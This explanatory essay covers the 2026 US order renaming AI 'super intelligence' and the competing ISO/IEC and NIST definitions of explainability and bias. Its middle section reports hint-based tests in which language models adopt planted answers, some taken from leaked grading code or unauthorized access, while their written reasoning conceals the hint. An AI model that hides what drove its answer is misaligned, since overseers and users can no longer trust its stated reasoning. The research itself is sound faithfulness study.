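The November 2026 draft uses "SI systems" (short for "Super Intelligence") where earlier editions used "AI systems". The change was unrelated to research on terminology.

President Trump announced the new name for AI on 22 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

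Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Trump signed it on 29 September, and by the next day NIST's main topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. The State Department had told diplomats in its international organizations bureau to use the new term by 23 September, before the order was signed, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

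#### The same scope under a new name

The order defines SI as whatever the existing federal statute defines as "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies covered. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

The clearest example is *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. NIH copied the statute's definition but replaced "artificial" with "[Super]". The definition begins by describing a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Such systems take input from machines and people, automatically build models from it, and use the models to suggest options.

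The shopkeeper's spreadsheet arguably qualifies, and so may count as a super intelligence in federal usage, because the shopkeeper can use its forecast to decide how much ice cream to order.

Federal bank supervisors have also adopted the term SI, but they define it more loosely, to include the promise, potential and advancing capabilities of the technologies. This addition is hard to apply because a bank can't list the promise of its systems the way it can list the systems themselves. Two parts of the government have therefore already defined SI differently on the basis of the same order.

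#### Support and criticism

The White House argues that "Super Intelligence" captures the promise of today's systems better than "artificial intelligence" does, because they do more than imitate human intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a technology executive, Guy Zidkia, who says the term reflects a shift from specialized programs to more versatile systems. Six technology leaders, including the heads of Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, showed their support by signing a page of the order, Stanciuc reported.

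This argument works better for the most advanced systems than for the order's definition, which includes much simpler ones. It also conflicts with an older meaning of "superintelligence", which was already an "existing term of art", as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. The term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in virtually every field. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence in roughly that sense, but under the order's definition the same ban would cover spam filters.

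Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". If Lieu is right, "SI" will have a different meaning in a bill than in an agency's report on it.

Giella found that agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that senior NASA officials pressed staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, which worried some employees.

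The practical damage is limited for now because readers can usually replace "SI" with "AI" without changing the meaning. But organizations have to manage two vocabularies that may not match in every legal setting, as Dickey warned in *AI by any other name?* (2026). The problem is worse for NIST because its job includes promoting common terms. Its drafts are meant to inform other standards, and international standards still use "AI".

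The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal appears to be public yet. A definition limited to the most capable systems would fit the name better, but the use of "SI" in documents agencies have issued since September would no longer match the legal definition.

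## Why "explainability" and "bias" are still hard to define

"Explainability" and "bias" appear on most lists of what makes AI trustworthy, and both ISO/IEC and NIST have published definitions of them. However, the same system can count as explainable or biased under one definition but not under another.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because of her ZIP code. The bank tells her in a letter that her debts are too high. Her debts would have justified a refusal, but the software gave them no weight. She understands the letter, but it is wrong about how the software reached its decision.

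ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A letter that cites a person's debts as the reason for an AI system's decision does not meet this definition if the debts did not influence the result.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, defines explainability and interpretability separately. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", while interpretability is the meaning of a system's output in the context of its intended purpose. NIST adds that explainability can show "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability can show "why".

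ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), known as TS 6254, defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behavior. Providing those reasons therefore counts as explainability in ISO/IEC's sense but interpretability in NIST's. ISO/IEC admit in the introduction that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", and they use "explainability" as an umbrella term.

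Under the final draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254, a reason can be a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which is sufficient for choosing the decision whether or not it affected the decision. The bank's letter is a justification, so it counts as an explanation.

The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) treats the accuracy of an explanation as a separate requirement. Its "explanation" principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, and "meaningful" requires that the intended audience understand them. "Explanation accuracy" requires a correct account of the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. "Knowledge limits" requires a system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

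| Definition | Who must understand | What the explanation covers | Does the bank's letter pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Humans | Important factors influencing results | No |
| AI RMF, explainability | Nobody specified | Mechanisms behind the system's operation | No |
| AI RMF, interpretability | Nobody specified | Meaning of the output, given the system's purpose | Unclear |
| NIST's four principles | The intended audience | Outputs, processes or both | Yes on "explanation" and "meaningful", no on "explanation accuracy" |
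| TS 6254, read with its final draft | A given human audience | Reasons for behavior | Yes, as a justification |

The accuracy principle was stricter in NIST's 2020 draft, which required an explanation to reflect the system's process for generating the output, according to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020). The final text also accepts a correct reason alone, so a bank could satisfy it by telling a borrower "your ZIP code counted against you". That seems sensible, since few borrowers want to know how the model calculated its result.

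Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020) objected in *Comment Template for First Public Draft of Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the draft's "explanation" principle missed aspects of quality such as accuracy and causal influence. Phillips and colleagues left quality to the other principles and noted that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy.

### Testing whether a model's reasoning is faithful

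Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and these steps look like an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as "faithful" to the extent that the written steps correspond to the model's actual reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this by planting hints. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. There were six kinds of hint:

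- the user suggests the answer;
- a scripted earlier reply makes it look as if the model has already chosen it;
- a black square marks the chosen option in ten sample questions and then in the real one;
- data attached to the question includes an answer key;
- leaked grading code reveals the answer;
- a message tells the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the system, and supplies the answer.

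If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint, and corrected the score for chance switches. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the models weren't leaving out the hints just to be brief.

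Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded during training for exploiting hints mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. Training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness modestly before the gains leveled off.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to their own earlier answers least often (35.5%) and hints involving unauthorized access most often (79.4%).

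DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score. In a third test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the model described the influence of a cue 59% of the time. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and the model may have changed between the tests.

The scoring method also affects the results. Young scored the same cases by two methods, which amount to two definitions of "acknowledge". One first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and counted any match as an acknowledgment. The other used an AI model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, the phrase search and its follow-up checks gave an acknowledgment rate of 97.3%, while the AI judge gave 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one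 method and seventh by the other.

The newest replication, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covers 30 models. An automated system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the experiments, but a person had designed most of them. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints, which would make the test useless, but the replication found that the models still used them. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The replication could not reproduce DeepSeek-R1's 39% with a current AI judge, but an older judge gave a similar figure from the same transcripts.

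These tests are good evidence that models can produce readable but unfaithful reasoning, but weak evidence of how often they do, because the rate depends heavily on the hint and the judge. The newest models also show only a summary of their reasoning, so a low score could be partly due to what the summary left out.

A model that switches to a professor's suggested answer, then presents a tidy scientific argument for it without mentioning the suggestion, has done much the same as the bank. One could object that it left out a reason rather than giving a false one, and Phillips and colleagues do allow simple explanations to omit detail, but a hint that changed the answer is hardly a detail. The model's reasoning meets the criteria for "explanation" and "meaningful", and could pass as a justification under the draft of TS 6254, but it fails the ISO/IEC 22989 definition because it omits an important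 factor.

Whether a system is explainable also depends on the audience. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A developer who reads the trace may therefore learn the reason for an answer when a customer who sees only the answer does not. The definition in TS 6254 allows for this difference by referring to "a given human audience", but the one in ISO/IEC 22989 does not, because it refers only to "humans".

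### What "bias" can mean

In statistics, bias is the expected value of an estimate minus the true value, which involves no judgment about fairness. A kitchen scale is biased if it always reads five grams too high, but merely imprecise if it reads five grams high as often as five grams low, because those errors cancel out on average.

ISO/IEC defines bias in AI as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups (quoted in Smith, 2023, *Operationalising AI bias standards*). By this definition, a spam filter is biased because it treats spam differently from other mail, as it is designed to. ISO/IEC's technical report on bias acknowledges that some bias is necessary for a system to meet its objectives, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. The report therefore focuses on "unwanted" bias, so someone has to decide which biases are unwanted.

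NIST SP 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev et al., 2022), divides bias by source into three categories, none of which requires intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain groups. Statistical and computational bias comes from data and algorithms, for example when a sample doesn't represent the population. Human bias comes from how people think, such as when an official fills a gap in someone's file with an assumption about their neighborhood.

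NIST points out in the AI RMF that a system can have little harmful bias and still be unfair, for instance if people with disabilities can't use it. The framework doesn't give a single definition of fairness, because ideas of fairness vary between cultures and applications.

### A perfect classifier that may still be biased

Suppose an employer uses software to select qualified applicants from two groups of 100 people each. Group A has 50 qualified members and group B has 20. The software selects exactly those 70 people, so it makes no errors in either group, but it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a difference of 30 percentage points.

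ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) describes several measures of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal selection rates across groups among qualified people, and also among unqualified people.

| Sense of "bias" or "unfairness" | Verdict on the software |
|---|---|
| Statistical bias | None: the estimated number of qualified people equals the true number in each group |
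| ISO/IEC's systematic difference in treatment | Biased if one compares the groups' selection rates, but not if one compares equally qualified people across groups |
| Systemic bias (SP 1270) | Depends on why group B has fewer qualified members, such as worse schools |
| Human bias (SP 1270) | Depends on how people set the requirements and use the results |
| Unfairness, by demographic parity | Unfair, by 30 points |
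| Unfairness, by equalized odds | Fair: all qualified people and no unqualified people are selected in both groups |

More accurate software can't settle this. If the employer selects 35 people from each group, it has to reject at least 15 qualified people in group A and accept at least 15 unqualified people in group B, for a minimum of 30 errors. The minimum is the same for any equal number *s* between 20 and 50, because the employer wrongly rejects at least 50 − *s* people in group A and wrongly accepts at least *s* − 20 in group B, which add up to 30. Outside that range, the minimum is higher. When the groups differ in how many members are qualified, no software can satisfy demographic parity without making mistakes.

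The example also assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. Suppose "qualified" means "rated highly by past managers", and the managers overlooked 15 good people in group B. The software would still match the records without error, but it would miss 15 of the 35 people in group B who could do the job. It would be biased even in the statistical sense, and a test that used the same records would not reveal the bias.

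### The political dispute over bias

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI RMF. NIST acknowledges the instruction in an online note above the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the day the plan came out. Its "Unbiased AI Principles" require the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Here bias means a political slant in a model's answers. The government reasoned that developers had put DEI ahead of accuracy, and its examples included an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

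The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the government was pressuring companies to adopt its own ideology. It also warned that companies might abandon work to reduce racial and gender bias, and that doing so would make their models less accurate and more harmful.

Both sides have a point about "bias". Changing the race of the Founding Fathers makes a picture less accurate, and a purely statistical definition would count such an error as bias if it were consistent. But "neutral" is no easier to define than "fair". A neutral answer on climate change could mean giving equal space to both political parties' views or plainly reporting the scientific evidence. The order's demand for truth favors the second.

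The revision was still unfinished in late 2026, as far as NIST's public pages show. In August, a notice on the online framework said a revised version was in progress. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September, doesn't mention a revised framework. NIST is delaying changes to the framework's Playbook, a set of suggested actions, until the revision is done, according to *Measure*.

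NIST probably can't solve the problem by deleting words, because the defense authorization act for 2021 still requires it to define fairness and bias, and an action plan can't repeal that law. Companies also have their own legal duties. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a compliance vendor's blog post, advises lenders to keep testing for bias because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act apply regardless of the framework's wording.

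### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement arises because several disciplines use the same word differently. A statistician and a lawyer can both call a system biased and mean different things, without disagreeing about any fact. More specific labels, such as "statistical bias", easily fix this.

Labels don't help when a definition contains a value judgment. Whether a bias is "unwanted" or "harmful" depends on what people want and what they count as harm. Two people can agree on every number in the hiring example and still disagree about whether the employer should select 20 people from group B or 35. A standards committee can adopt one answer, but losing the vote gives people no reason to change their minds.

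Explainability suffers more from a lack of measurements. Most people would probably agree that an explanation should be true, but that is hard to check when nobody can directly observe how a large model reached its answer. The hint test gets around this by controlling one influence on the answer, but it tells researchers little about the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) concludes that the cases researchers use to validate faithfulness measures are still tied to particular tasks, which limits how far the results apply to other tasks.

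Legal consequences make people less willing to compromise on a definition of bias. Schwartz and colleagues added a section on American law because commenters insisted that bias in AI could not be separated from discrimination law. US courts have recognized disparate treatment, meaning less favorable treatment because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The perfect classifier doesn't use group membership, so it would probably avoid a disparate treatment claim, but its 30-point gap could support a disparate impact claim. An employer therefore has a financial interest in defining bias by errors, and a rejected applicant in defining it by selection rates.

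### Definitions tied to a task and a test

A definition can work well if it applies to one task and comes with a test. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in October 2024, covers unwanted bias only in classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). Buyers can use it to set acceptance criteria, and developers can use it to plan tests.

IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias, takes a more procedural approach. Developers keep a "bias profile", a record of who the system could affect, which biases they considered and what they did about them. A hospital and a bank can therefore both follow the standard without having to use the same measure of fairness.

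A contract for the hiring software could define bias as a difference of more than five percentage points between the groups in the share of qualified applicants rejected. It would also need to specify the test data and who decides which applicants are qualified. The perfect classifier would pass this test, and a lawyer who preferred equal selection rates would know which definition to renegotiate.

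The same approach works for explanations. *CRoS* (2026), a study of how to make written reasoning more faithful, uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help. It adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The score is the share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence, out of those in which the model adopts the wrong answer. A buyer could require a score of 90%, as long as the contract also named the judge that scores the reasoning, since changing the judge can change the score considerably.

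Such a definition covers only what the test measures. A model's explanation could include every planted hint and still omit other influences, and software that passes the hiring test could fail a different one in a hospital. In the AI RMF Playbook, NIST advises organizations to document any risks or qualities they cannot measure or choose not to. For the hiring contract, that would include the possibility that past managers had overlooked good people in group B.
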